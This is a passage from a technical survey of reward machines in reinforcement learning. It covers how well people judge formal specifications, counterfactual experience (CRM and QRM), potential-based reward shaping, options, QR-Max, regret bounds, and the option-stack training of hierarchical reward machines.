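| Determinism | one state at a time, with the initial states of the machines it calls |
| Reachable accepting states | each machine once for each context that restricts its start |
| Property automaton with m states | each machine up to m times for each such context |
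| Reward loops | the edges of each machine separately |
| Comparison with another hierarchy | in the worst case, combinations of both flattened machines |

The entry for reward loops follows from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' rule that only the root machine's rewards count towards the task. A loop in a called machine cannot raise the whole task's return, but it can still spoil training on that subtask, so the designer should check every machine that gives intermediate rewards.

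### Can people judge whether a specification matches their intent?

All these checks compare the machine with something else the designer wrote, such as a test, a property or a second machine. A person still has to decide whether the specification as a whole describes the right task. Researchers often present formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, but Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made this kind of claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone other than the authors.

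They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom they counted as familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag, with a specification of the blue team's movements in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic with numerical conditions and time limits. The participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, and could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a plan that loses.

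Accuracy averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, while guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. Participants saw the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. Participants familiar with formal methods were somewhat more accurate, but they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

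Most of the errors were dangerous ones, in which participants accepted an invalid specification. Participants were right more often than not when the specification was valid, but wrong more often than not when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop after finding one winning plan instead of considering all the plans that the specification allows.

Having people work through examples first has not solved the problem. In a later version of the game, with 55 participants and only two possible answers, two groups had to draw paths that satisfied the specification before judging it. They were right 66% and 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the group that drew nothing, a difference that was not statistically significant.

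The same bias appears with specifications written in a familiar language. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a function's output is correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. English explanations did not improve accuracy overall, and poor explanations made the programmers more confident. One faulty assertion was meant to test whether any two numbers in a list are close together. It should only have avoided comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers, a mistake as easy to overlook as a missing negation in a reward machine.

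People do better when they judge a single run. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested whether students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic could tell if a given trace satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, though these participants had more training and only two answers to choose from. Errors are still common enough to matter, and Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found mistakes even among experts.

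*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a more favourable result. People with no training in logic searched for clips of an agent's behaviour using a guided interface that expressed their searches in LTLf. They were good at writing the searches and understanding the results, although some struggled with the constraints. But finding a clip that fits a description is easier than ruling out every bad behaviour the description allows.

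None of these experiments used reward machines, so their percentages do not carry over directly. Some of the difficulties with temporal logic come from operators such as "until", which automata do not have. An automaton also shows the stages of the task explicitly, and a person can follow a trace through it step by step. But judging a whole automaton still means thinking about every trace it accepts, and the bias towards "valid" also appeared with English text, decision trees and Python.

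A little evidence on nested diagrams comes from Cruz-Lemus, Genero and Manso (2005), who studied statecharts, software design diagrams whose states can contain other states. Their earlier experiments had found no apparent effect of nesting on how well people understood the diagrams, but a new experiment and its replication found that nesting helped somewhat. These diagrams had no reward functions or contexts, so it remains untested whether a hierarchy of reward machines is easier to check than its flat equivalent.

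### Asking people about single traces

If people judge single traces better than whole specifications, a program can choose the most useful traces to ask them about. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) does this for LTLf. The program lists all formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with the answers so far. It takes its current best guess and another candidate, finds a trace that only one of them accepts, and asks the user whether that trace is acceptable. Each answer eliminates every formula it contradicts, including one of these two.

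In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow each pickup at some point, so it accepts the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}. The program shows this trace to the user, who rejects it, and the candidate is eliminated.

In tests on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates, the program found every target when it compared its guess with all the other candidates. After an initial sample of ten traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions if it could ask about any trace, and 2.5 if it asked only about traces that could occur in the environment. However, a simulated user gave all the answers, and the guarantee assumes that every label is correct, so a person who misjudges one trace could eliminate the right formula.

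A designer can apply the same idea to reward machines by finding the shortest trace on which two candidates differ. For BOOK, one candidate might include the missing lava edge in b₃ and the other might not. The designer then only has to decide whether an agent that touches lava after making the paper and leather has failed.

Demonstrations are another source of single examples. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people wrote specifications for how objects should be arranged, and mostly disagreed that the result captured what they intended. Specifications inferred from their demonstrations were more reliable than either their formal specifications or descriptions in words.

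### Machines that allow every plan

The opposite danger to the lava mistake is that a specification can rule out good solutions, as BOOK does with the gather-first plan. The agent needs to collect two materials and turn each into a product, and it can do these four steps in six orders. BOOK accepts only the two in which the agent finishes one product before starting the other. Training cannot recover the other four, even if one of them is the fastest.

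Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, avoid this by generating the machine from a description of what each high-level action requires and changes. In their version of CraftWorld, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or from wood and grass at a toolshed. The designer writes the action "use factory" with wood and iron as preconditions. Its effects are that the agent gains a bridge and loses those materials.

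A planning algorithm then finds every partial-order plan for the goal. A partial-order plan fixes the order of two actions only where one depends on the other, so the iron-bridge plan lets the agent collect the wood and the iron in either order. The bridge has two partial-order plans, which together allow four complete sequences of actions, and the reward machine combines all four. Each of its states records the planning states the agent has passed through so far. The machine gives a reward of −1 on every transition until the one that reaches the goal, which gives 0.

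This construction produces nine states for the bridge and would produce 20 for the book, assuming the machine has separate events for making the paper and making the leather. Merging states with the same work remaining would reduce the 20 to 10, including the final state.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the combined machine is at least as good as one for a machine made from a single partial-order plan, which is at least as good as one for a machine made from a single fixed sequence. This is because each larger set of plans contains the smaller one, so the agent loses no options. An optimal policy for the combined machine is also optimal for the underlying task if the description is adequate for the goal, meaning that a fastest solution passes through the events of some plan in an order that the plan allows.

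Experiments tested the method on three tasks: building a bridge, collecting gold, and collecting either gold or a gem. Each task had ten maps of 41 × 41 cells, and each agent trained for 10 million steps. On all three tasks, the agent with the combined machine earned higher rewards than agents whose machines came from single plans. On one map, it collected the gem in 60 steps. An agent restricted to the rope bridge took 63 steps to get the gold, and one restricted to the iron bridge had not learned to finish the task by the end of training.

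The agent with the combined machine learned more slowly in every task because this flexibility gave it more possibilities to explore, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Varricchione and colleagues recommend the method mainly when the quality of the final policy matters most.

The designer also has to check the action descriptions rather than the order of the steps. If the description omits grass, the machine cannot include the rope bridge, however many plans the algorithm finds. If "use factory" lacks iron as a precondition, the machine accepts a bridge made from wood alone. Each action description is smaller than a whole reward machine, and a person can check it without imagining every possible trace.

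## Training with a single machine

Methods for training an agent on a flat machine differ mainly in how much they use the machine's diagram. A hierarchy has to do better than these methods to justify its extra complexity.

### Q-learning on the product

The simplest method is ordinary Q-learning on the product of environment and machine states. After a step from s to s′ that moves the machine from u to u′, the agent updates a single estimate:

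Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ]

Any other learning algorithm for Markov decision processes can replace Q-learning here and keep its own guarantees. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this method as their baseline.

The agent needs to know u for this. A network with memory could in principle work it out from the events, but Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, found that reward alone often fails to teach it. Allchin's agents saw every symbol a hidden automaton read, chose about half the symbols themselves, and got a reward of 1 if the automaton finished in an accepting state. A recurrent network trained on the correct answers identified the hidden state perfectly, so it had enough memory. When the same kind of network learned only from reward, Allchin often could not recover the state from its internal activity.

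The failures were most common on permutation automata, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. Of 103 such automata, 86 failed the test, though other automata can fail too. A machine that gives a reward on every second visit to the office is a permutation automaton, since each visit swaps its two states. The coffee machine isn't, because coffee leads to u₁ from both u₀ and u₁.

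Giving the agent the machine state avoids this problem. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen point out in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) that it can even make up for an agent's limited view of its environment. Adding the machine state to the current observation makes the task Markovian if the two together predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. This is a theoretical result, and none of the agents in their experiments received the machine state.

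### Counterfactual experiences

Product Q-learning updates value estimates only for the machine state that the agent is in. Suppose an agent without coffee stands at (4, 5), directly above the office, and steps down into it. The agent learns only that this step is a poor way to get coffee, even though the diagram shows that the same step would have completed the task if the agent had been carrying coffee.

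Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After every step, the agent asks what each machine state ū would have done with the same label, and creates one training example for each:

(s, ū, a, reward from ū, s′, δ(ū, L(s, a, s′)))

The step into the office gives two examples:

| Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward | Target for "step down" at (4, 5) |
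|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet), the actual state | u₀ | 0 | 0.9 × the best estimate at the office without coffee |
| u₁ (has coffee), counterfactual | u_A | 1 | 1 |

The accepting and rejecting states need no examples because the task ends there. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an initial estimate of 0, the second example raises the value of stepping down with coffee to 0.5, and a second visit raises it to 0.75. The agent can learn the whole route to the office this way before it ever finds the coffee.

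Under its usual conditions, Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy with these extra examples. The standard proof requires each example's next state to come from the correct probability distribution. Holding coffee does not change where a step leads, and the diagram determines the next machine state, so a step observed in u₀ is also a valid sample for u₁. Any other algorithm that learns from these examples must be off-policy, as Q-learning is.

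The argument fails if the machine state affects how the environment behaves, for example if an agent slips more often when carrying coffee and s does not include what it carries. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) covers tasks whose dynamics change from one phase to the next. A step is then valid only for machine states in the phase where it was taken, and an agent that misjudges the phase updates all the states of the wrong phase with a misleading example. The paper's algorithm omits counterfactual updates by default.

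Two later papers extend the idea. *About Time* (2025) adds timing constraints to reward machines and creates examples with different clock readings and delays. This significantly increased returns and shortened episodes in a taxi task and a frozen-lake task. *Do It for HER* combines CRM with hindsight experience replay, in which the agent learns from a failed attempt by treating the place it reached as the goal. The combined method copies each run once for every automaton state and then applies hindsight experience replay to the copies, which produces two artificial runs per state.

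### The earlier version, QRM

The 2018 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues used the same idea in Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. After each step, it updates every one of them:

Q_u(s, a) ← Q_u(s, a) + α [ r_u + γ max Q_u′(s′, a′) − Q_u(s, a) ], where u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′))

Here r_u is the reward the machine would have given in state u. The target uses the Q-function of the next machine state, so the value of a delivery reaches the earlier stage of finding coffee.

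With tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates, since one large table is the same as several small ones side by side. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. In the box of coloured balls, the two performed about equally well, but CRM needed a network with three layers of 1,024 units, while each QRM network had six layers of 64 units. CRM is much easier to add to existing algorithms because it only adds examples to the store of past experience.

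### Shaping the reward

Counterfactual examples help little if the agent rarely reaches a rewarding event at all. Reward shaping addresses this by adding rewards along the way. To do this without changing the task, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999 to give every state a potential Φ and replace the reward r with:

r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine alone. They treat each label as an action that the agent can choose freely, so every edge takes one step, and find the value v(u) of each machine state:

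v(u) = max over labels σ of [ r(u, σ) + γ v(δ(u, σ)) ]

With γ = 0.9, the coffee machine has v(u₁) = 1 and v(u₀) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and its final states have a value of 0. The 2022 paper then sets the potential to minus the value, Φ = −v. Waiting in u₀ earns 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09, for example. The opposite sign, Φ = v, gives quite different rewards:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped, Φ = −v | Shaped, Φ = v |
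|---|---|---|---|
| wait in u₀ (no coffee yet) | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| get the coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wait in u₁ (has coffee) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| deliver the coffee | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| break a decoration in u₀ | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| break a decoration in u₁ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

"Waiting" covers every step that leaves the machine state unchanged, including walking towards the coffee. With the printed sign, an agent that looks only at the next reward would rather break a decoration than wait, and would rather wait than pick up the coffee, although Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that this sign encourages progress because waiting earns slightly more with coffee than without. The opposite sign penalises waiting and breaking things but not advancing.

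Neither sign changes the optimal policy. If Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are the potentials at successive time steps, the extra rewards contribute

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

to the return. Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the final potential is 0. All runs from the same starting state therefore gain or lose the same amount:

| Run | Original return | Φ = −v | Φ = v |
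|---|---|---|---|
| get the coffee on step 1, deliver it on step 4 | 0.73 | 1.63 | −0.17 |
| break a decoration on step 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| wait in u₀ for ever | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

Delivery is 0.73 better than the other two in every column. This is also why a designer cannot use the potentials to make failure worse than success, since all final states must have the same potential.

The sign does affect how the agent explores. Malegaonkar and colleagues note that Wiewiora related shaping to a change in the initial estimates in 2003. For Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to those estimates. In the gridworld experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues, all estimates started at 2, so shaping with the printed sign is equivalent to starting them at 1.1 in u₀ and 1 in u₁. The best possible values there are 0.9 and 1, so untried actions still look attractive, but the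 agent has less overestimation to correct. The opposite sign would be equivalent to starting the estimates at 2.9 and 3.

If the estimates start at 0 instead, the opposite sign works better because it is equivalent to starting them at 0.9 and 1. The printed sign is equivalent to starting them at −0.9 and −1, so the agent tends to repeat the first action it tried, as that action's estimate rises above the others. A designer who copies the shaping formula therefore also has to check the initial estimates.

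Allchin used the positive sign and set each hidden state's potential to the exact probability of success from that state under the best possible play. This helped his agents learn the hidden state about as well as agents trained directly to predict it. Values computed from a reward machine alone are much cruder because they don't account for the distance between the coffee and the office.

### One option for each edge

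Toro Icarte and colleagues also turn the machine into a set of options. Each edge from u to v becomes an option that can start whenever the machine is in u and ends when the machine leaves u or the episode ends. A higher-level policy chooses among the options available in the current machine state.

An option for the edge from u to v earns the machine's ordinary reward, plus:

- a bonus r⁺ if the machine moves from u to v;
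- a penalty r⁻ if the machine moves from u to any other state;
- nothing if the machine stays in u.

In the gridworlds, the bonus was 1 and the penalty was 0, so an option that caused the wrong transition ended without a bonus. The higher-level policy learns from the machine's own rewards. It keeps an estimate Q(s, u, v) for each option and updates it with the usual rule for options, which discounts the value of the next choice by γᵏ when an option lasts k steps.

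The machine for delivering both coffee and mail has nine options, including five that move it to another state and four that keep it in its current state. At the start, the higher-level policy can choose to fetch the coffee or the mail first, depending on which is closer. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the options for staying in the same state and for reaching a bad final state, such as the one that follows breaking a decoration. The coffee task then has two options, "get the coffee" and "deliver it".

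All the options learn from every step. If the agent enters the office while running the "get the coffee" option, the delivery option gets a training example with a reward of 1 from the machine and a bonus of 1. This makes early learning fast, but the method can converge to a suboptimal policy because each option is trained without regard to what comes after its own edge.

### What the experiments found

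Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods in four environments. In the office, they trained agents on four tasks in turn in 60 runs, and only on delivering coffee and mail in another 60. CRM learned optimal policies for all four tasks much sooner than product Q-learning. The one-layer option method learned faster than CRM at first but converged on worse policies. The results were similar on ten crafting tasks in a larger gridworld, where product Q-learning made hardly any progress. CRM also learned the best policies for the ten tasks in the box of coloured balls.

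Shaping improved product Q-learning and CRM in the gridworlds, but it made the option method worse, and Toro Icarte and colleagues are not certain why. Shaping made every method perform worse when agents trained on all ten ball tasks together.

In the first task, the running robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points, A and B. By the end of training, CRM completed nine laps on average and the option method about six. The baseline, DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, was no better than random even after 30 million training steps. When the robot happens to reach A while it is supposed to go to B, CRM gets a useful counterfactual example, so it finds rewards much more often.

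In the second task, the chain of markers, counterfactual examples cannot provide the reward until the robot reaches the last marker. With the option method, which gives a bonus at every marker, the robot learned to finish in under 90 steps. With CRM, it finished in 120 steps in some runs, but the results were unreliable.

These gains in experience cost computing time, because CRM makes one update per machine state and the option method makes one per edge. The average running times were:

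| Environment | Product | CRM | One-layer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Crafting, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Crafting, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Coloured balls, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
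| Coloured balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Running robot, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Running robot, chain | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

CRM needs the most extra computation when there are many tasks, because it then creates examples for every state of every machine at each step. The extra computation is usually worthwhile for a robot that wears out or a slow simulator. But with the 1,024-state machine for ten errands, CRM would make about a thousand updates per step.

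### Learning the floor plan once

Unlike CRM, which copies each step to every machine state, the QR-Max algorithm of Trapasso and colleagues builds a model of the environment. It counts how often each action leads from one cell to another, regardless of the machine state. After enough visits (39 in the experiments), it treats the action's outcome as known and uses it to plan for all machine states. Until then, it assumes that the action leads to the highest possible reward, so the agent tries it.

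With the ten-errand machine on a grid of 108 cells and four actions, QR-Max needs at most 108 × 4 × 39 = 16,848 observations of the environment and 108 × 1,024 = 110,592 of the machine. R-Max, the older algorithm it builds on, would need 108 × 1,024 × 4 × 39, or about 17 million observations, if it treated every pair of cell and machine state separately.

Trapasso and colleagues measured how many steps each algorithm took to reach a policy statistically indistinguishable from an optimal one. QR-Max observes the current machine state but has to learn the diagram, while its variant QR-MaxRM is given the diagram from the start.

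| Task | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM | R-Max on the product | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter, coffee and office, 10 × 10 | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| office with decorations, 12 × 9 | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| two coffee machines in a maze, 15 × 15 | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

Knowing the diagram as well as the current state reduced the number of steps by a factor of 3.5 to almost 8. In the maze, good coffee was worth 1,000 and regular coffee from a nearer machine was worth 1. QRM delivered the regular coffee for millions of steps before switching to the good coffee. QR-Max works only with discrete states and actions, although an extension handles continuous states by grouping them.

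### Regret bounds

Theory supports the idea of sharing what the agent learns about the environment. Regret is the total reward that an agent loses during training compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. Let H be the length of an episode, T the total number of steps, and |S|, |A| and |U| the numbers of environment states, actions and machine states. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, compare these growth rates, leaving out constants and logarithms:

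| Algorithm | Regret |
|---|---|
| a standard algorithm on the product | at least √(H × \|U\| × \|S\| × \|A\| × T) |
| Bourel and colleagues (2023), first algorithm | at most H × √(\|S\| × \|A\| × T) |
| Bourel and colleagues (2023), second algorithm | at most H × \|S\| × √(\|A\| × T) |
| Lin and Zhang, for large T | at most √(H × \|S\| × \|A\| × T) |

Bourel and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the rate in the last row. The number of machine states appears only in the first row, so with 1,024 states, a standard algorithm's guarantee is √1,024 = 32 times worse than the best possible. Bourel and colleagues' first algorithm improves on the product only if the machine has more states than an episode has steps, which is rare for small machines like the coffee machine. Lin and Zhang removed that restriction.

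Their algorithm also handles machines with random transitions. In their example, when a warehouse robot arrives to collect an item, the item is not ready 20% of the time. The designer must supply the machine, including these probabilities, and the agent learns only how the environment responds to its actions.

T counts as large only if it is at least H³ × |S|³ × |A|² steps, and |S| × |A| must also be at least H. For the 12 × 9 office grid with episodes of 100 steps, the minimum T is about 20 trillion steps, while QR-MaxRM found an optimal policy on a map of that size in 3,125 steps. The bounds explain why having more machine states need not slow down learning, but they are far too loose to predict how long an agent must train.

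## Training with the option stack

An agent that follows a hierarchy of reward machines makes decisions at several levels. In BOOK, it decides whether to make the paper or the leather first, and on every step it decides whether to turn or move forward. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues train options for both kinds of decision, and the agent tracks its running options in an option stack. The first entry is the option chosen at the root, and the last is the option that picks the actions.

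### Formula options and call options

A hierarchy can have any number of decision levels, but Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out on their poster that the agent makes only two types of decision. It chooses either a subgoal within a machine or an action that leads towards a subgoal.

The agent's options come from the edges of the machines. An edge that calls the leaf provides a formula option, in which the agent uses basic actions to make a formula true. An edge that calls any other machine provides a call option, in which the agent chooses further options to complete the called machine. If the formula on an edge has several alternatives joined by "or", the agent gets a separate option for each.

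The goal of a formula option combines the formula on the edge with the context accumulated from the calls above it. The first edge of PAPER therefore gives two options, because BOOK calls PAPER with the context ¬rabbit from b₀ and with the context "true" from b₂. BOOK has six formula options in total:

| Machine and state | Accumulated context | Goal, which determines the Q-function |
|---|---|---|
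| PAPER, p₀ | ¬rabbit | sugarcane ∧ ¬rabbit |
| PAPER, p₀ | true | sugarcane |
| PAPER, p₁ | true | workbench |
| LEATHER, ℓ₀ | true | rabbit |
| LEATHER, ℓ₁ | true | workbench |
| BOOK, b₃ | true | table |

Options with the same goal share a Q-function, so the agent learns only once how to reach the workbench and uses the result for both the paper and the leather. On the flat version of BOOK, the one-layer option method of Toro Icarte and colleagues would train nine options, one per edge, and four of them would lead to the workbench.

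BOOK also has four call options:

| State in which the agent chooses it | Called machine | Context of the call | Q-function that the option follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | PAPER | ¬rabbit | PAPER's |
| b₀ | LEATHER | true | LEATHER's |
| b₁ | LEATHER | true | LEATHER's |
| b₂ | PAPER | true | PAPER's |

Every machine except the leaf has one Q-function, which estimates the value of each option the agent can choose inside that machine. The agent uses BOOK's Q-function to choose options in the root. A call option follows the Q-function of the machine it calls, so both calls to PAPER use the same one.

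Above the level of single actions, the agent has a choice only in b₀, between paper and leather, because every other state of the three machines has just one option. Other machines offer more choice. In the initial state of COMPASS, for example, the agent can go for the iron or for the second material.

Edges to rejecting states also produce options. In a grid with lava, the definition gives the agent a formula option whose goal is to reach the lava, and the agent has to learn, through the machine's Q-function, not to choose it. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoided this by leaving out the options that lead to bad final states.

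### Learning to reach a goal

The Q-function of a formula option, q_g(s, a), estimates how good action a is in state s for reaching the goal g. It does not take a machine state as input, because the way to the workbench is the same whatever the agent does there. A deep Q-network represents each function.

After every action, the agent stores the old state, the action, the new state and the new label in a replay buffer, from which it draws random batches of past steps for training. All the formula options share one buffer. The label shows which goals the agent has just reached, so a step taken on the way to the rabbit can also train the network for the sugarcane. This is called intra-option learning.

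Training reduces the average squared difference between the network's estimate and a target y:

loss = average of ( y − q_g(s, a) )²

y = r_g + γ max q_g⁻(s′, a′)

The reward r_g is 1 if the new label satisfies g and 0 otherwise, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The minus sign in q_g⁻ marks a target network, an older copy of the network that changes only at intervals, so the targets don't shift after every update. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use a double deep Q-network, in which the current network picks the best next action and the older copy estimates its value, making overestimates less likely.

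Suppose the agent steps onto the sugarcane, from where the workbench is four steps away, the rabbit six and the table eight. With γ = 0.9 and accurate estimates, this single step gives four different targets:

| Goal | Reward | Best estimate in the new cell | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| sugarcane | 1 | not used | 1 |
| workbench | 0 | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 | 0.66 |
| rabbit | 0 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.53 |
| table | 0 | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 | 0.43 |

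Counterfactual experience for a flat machine also reuses a step, but it makes one training example for each machine state. Here the number of targets depends on the number of different goals, regardless of how many machines and states use them.

The future term in the target is 0 if the step satisfies the goal or leads to a dead end. Reaching the table completes BOOK and ends the episode, but the target for the goal "rabbit" keeps its future term, because an agent with another task could walk on from the table to the rabbit. Lava ends every task, so a step into it has no future value for any goal. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues therefore assume that all tasks share their dead ends. If the same step were a dead end in one task but not in another, the shared buffer would produce conflicting targets, and they report that training then becomes unstable.

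Updating every formula network after every step would take a lot of computation when there are many goals. In the experiments, the agent updates four networks per step, chosen at random with higher probability for those with fewer updates so far. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that this performed about as well as updating all of them.

### Merging equivalent goals

The goals "sugarcane" and "sugarcane ∧ ¬rabbit" are different formulas, but no cell in CraftWorld contains both objects, so the same labels satisfy both and training a separate network for each would be wasteful. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use a formula tree to detect such cases.

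The root of the tree is the formula "true". A formula X goes above a formula Y if two conditions hold:

1. Every event and negated event in X also appears in Y.
2. Every label that the agent has observed so far satisfies either both formulas or neither.

Only the formulas directly below the root have their own networks; formulas further down use the network of the formula above them. For example, "sugarcane" is above "sugarcane ∧ ¬rabbit", so the two share a network and BOOK needs four formula networks instead of five.

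The tree depends on the labels observed so far, so it can change during training. In the box of coloured balls, "red" and "red ∧ ¬green" share a network until the agent first touches a red and a green ball at once. The label {red, green} satisfies only "red", so the agent removes "red ∧ ¬green" from its place below "red" and reinserts it from the top, which gives it its own network. The agent also updates the tree when a new formula appears, which can happen if it is learning the machines as well as the policies.

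The first condition means that the tree can leave equivalent goals unmatched. For example, "sugarcane ∧ ¬rabbit" and "sugarcane ∧ ¬iron" are equivalent in CraftWorld, but neither contains all the parts of the other. They share a network only if the formula "sugarcane" is also in the tree.

### Learning which option to choose

The Q-function of a machine Mᵢ has four inputs: the environment state s, the machine state u, the accumulated context Φ and a possible choice. The choice ⟨Mⱼ, φ⟩ consists of the called machine and the condition on the call. The loss has the same form as before:

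loss = average of ( yᵢ − qᵢ(s, u, Φ, ⟨Mⱼ, φ⟩) )²

yᵢ = r + γᵏ max qᵢ⁻(s′, u′, Φ′, ⟨Mⱼ′, φ′⟩)

This is the update for options that last several steps. The option takes k steps and ends in the environment state s′ and the machine state u′. The discounted reward over those steps is r, and the maximum is over the choices available in u′. If u′ is an accepting or rejecting state, the future term is 0. The new context Φ′ is "true" whenever the machine state has changed.

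For these networks, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues set γ to 0.99. Suppose that the agent chooses PAPER in b₀ and finishes it after seven steps, and that the best estimate in b₁ is 0.9. PAPER gives no reward towards the book, so the target for BOOK's network is

0 + 0.99⁷ × 0.9 ≈ 0.84.

Inside PAPER, the agent also chose to go from the sugarcane to the workbench, which took the last four of the seven steps. PAPER's own reward function gives a reward of 1 on reaching p_A, so the target for that choice is 0.99³ ≈ 0.97, with no future term.

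The formula networks use a discount factor of 0.9, which would be too low for the root of a long task. With that factor, a reward that arrives on the hundredth step is worth only about 0.00003 at the start, compared with 0.37 for a factor of 0.99. The lower factor is less of a problem for formula options because each one covers only part of the task.

Each machine has its own replay buffer with one entry per completed option, so these buffers fill much more slowly than the shared one. A complete run through BOOK adds three entries to the root's buffer, one each for the paper, the leather and the table. A machine's network starts training once its buffer contains 1,000 entries, so BOOK's network needs at least 334 completed books, or a larger number of partly completed ones. The shared buffer gets an entry on every step and must reach 100,000 before training starts, which takes at least 100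 episodes because each lasts at most 1,000 steps.

### What the networks take as input

In CraftWorld, the agent observes the whole grid as three layers of numbers. These give the type, colour and state of the object in each cell, and the state includes the direction the agent is facing. The observation doesn't show how much of the task is complete.

A formula network processes this grid with three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by a hidden layer of 256 units. It has one output for each action. A machine's network has the same structure, but two vectors join the processed grid before the hidden layer:

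- The machine state is a vector with one position per state, which contains a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere.
- The context is a vector with one position per event. It contains +1 if the event appears in the context, −1 if the event appears negated, and 0 if it doesn't appear.

For example, when the agent chooses inside PAPER after a call from b₀, the state vector is (1, 0, 0), with entries for p₀, p₁ and p_A in that order. The context vector has −1 in the position for the rabbit and 0 in the other nine. If the context is "true", all ten positions are 0. One vector is always enough because each alternative in a formula has its own option, so no option's context contains "or".

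A machine's network has one output for each different call in the machine. BOOK has four: PAPER with ¬rabbit, LEATHER with "true", PAPER with "true", and the leaf with "table". In b₀ only the first two are available, so the agent masks the others, ignoring their values when it chooses. Without the mask, it could choose to go to the table before it has made anything.

The agent also masks calls that contradict the context. Suppose another machine calls COMPASS with the context ¬iron. COMPASS can then only start with the second material, because no label satisfies iron ∧ ¬iron. After that step, the context is "true" again and iron is available as the next goal.

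During training, the agent sometimes ignores the estimates and chooses at random. For each formula, the probability of a random action falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first 2 million CraftWorld steps taken with that formula's policy. For each combination of machine state and context, the probability of a random option also falls from 1 to 0.1, reaching 0.1 after 10,000 options have ended. A goal that first appears late in training therefore still gets its own period of exploration. During testing, the agent always takes the choice with the highest estimate.

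### The training loop

One episode runs as follows:

```
begin in the root's initial state
with an empty call stack and an empty option stack

repeat until the episode ends:

    while the last option is not a formula option:
        choose an option and add it to the option stack

    take the action that the formula option picks
    read the new label and update the hierarchy state
    store the step and train the formula networks

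    going backwards from the last option:
        remove each option that has finished or been interrupted
        stop at the first option that is still running

    store the removed options that reached their goal
    train the machine networks

    if any option was removed:
        add an option for every open call that has none
```

The agent fills the stack by choosing options, starting from the current machine and state. If it chooses a call option, it makes its next choice in the initial state of the called machine, with the context of the call added. This always ends with a formula option, because no machine can call itself and so every chain of calls reaches the leaf. If the previous formula option is still running, the stack is already full and the agent takes the next action.

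The option stack can be ahead of the call stack, the record of open calls. When the agent chooses PAPER in b₀, the option stack contains PAPER and "reach the sugarcane", but the call stack stays empty until the agent actually steps on the sugarcane. If the agent compared the two stacks after every step, it would drop PAPER immediately. It therefore uses two different tests:

- A formula option ends when the hierarchy state changes in any way.
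- A call option ends when the call stack no longer contains the corresponding call, but the agent checks this only if every option below it has ended.

While the hierarchy state stays the same, the formula option continues and the agent checks nothing else. If the episode ends, all the options end.

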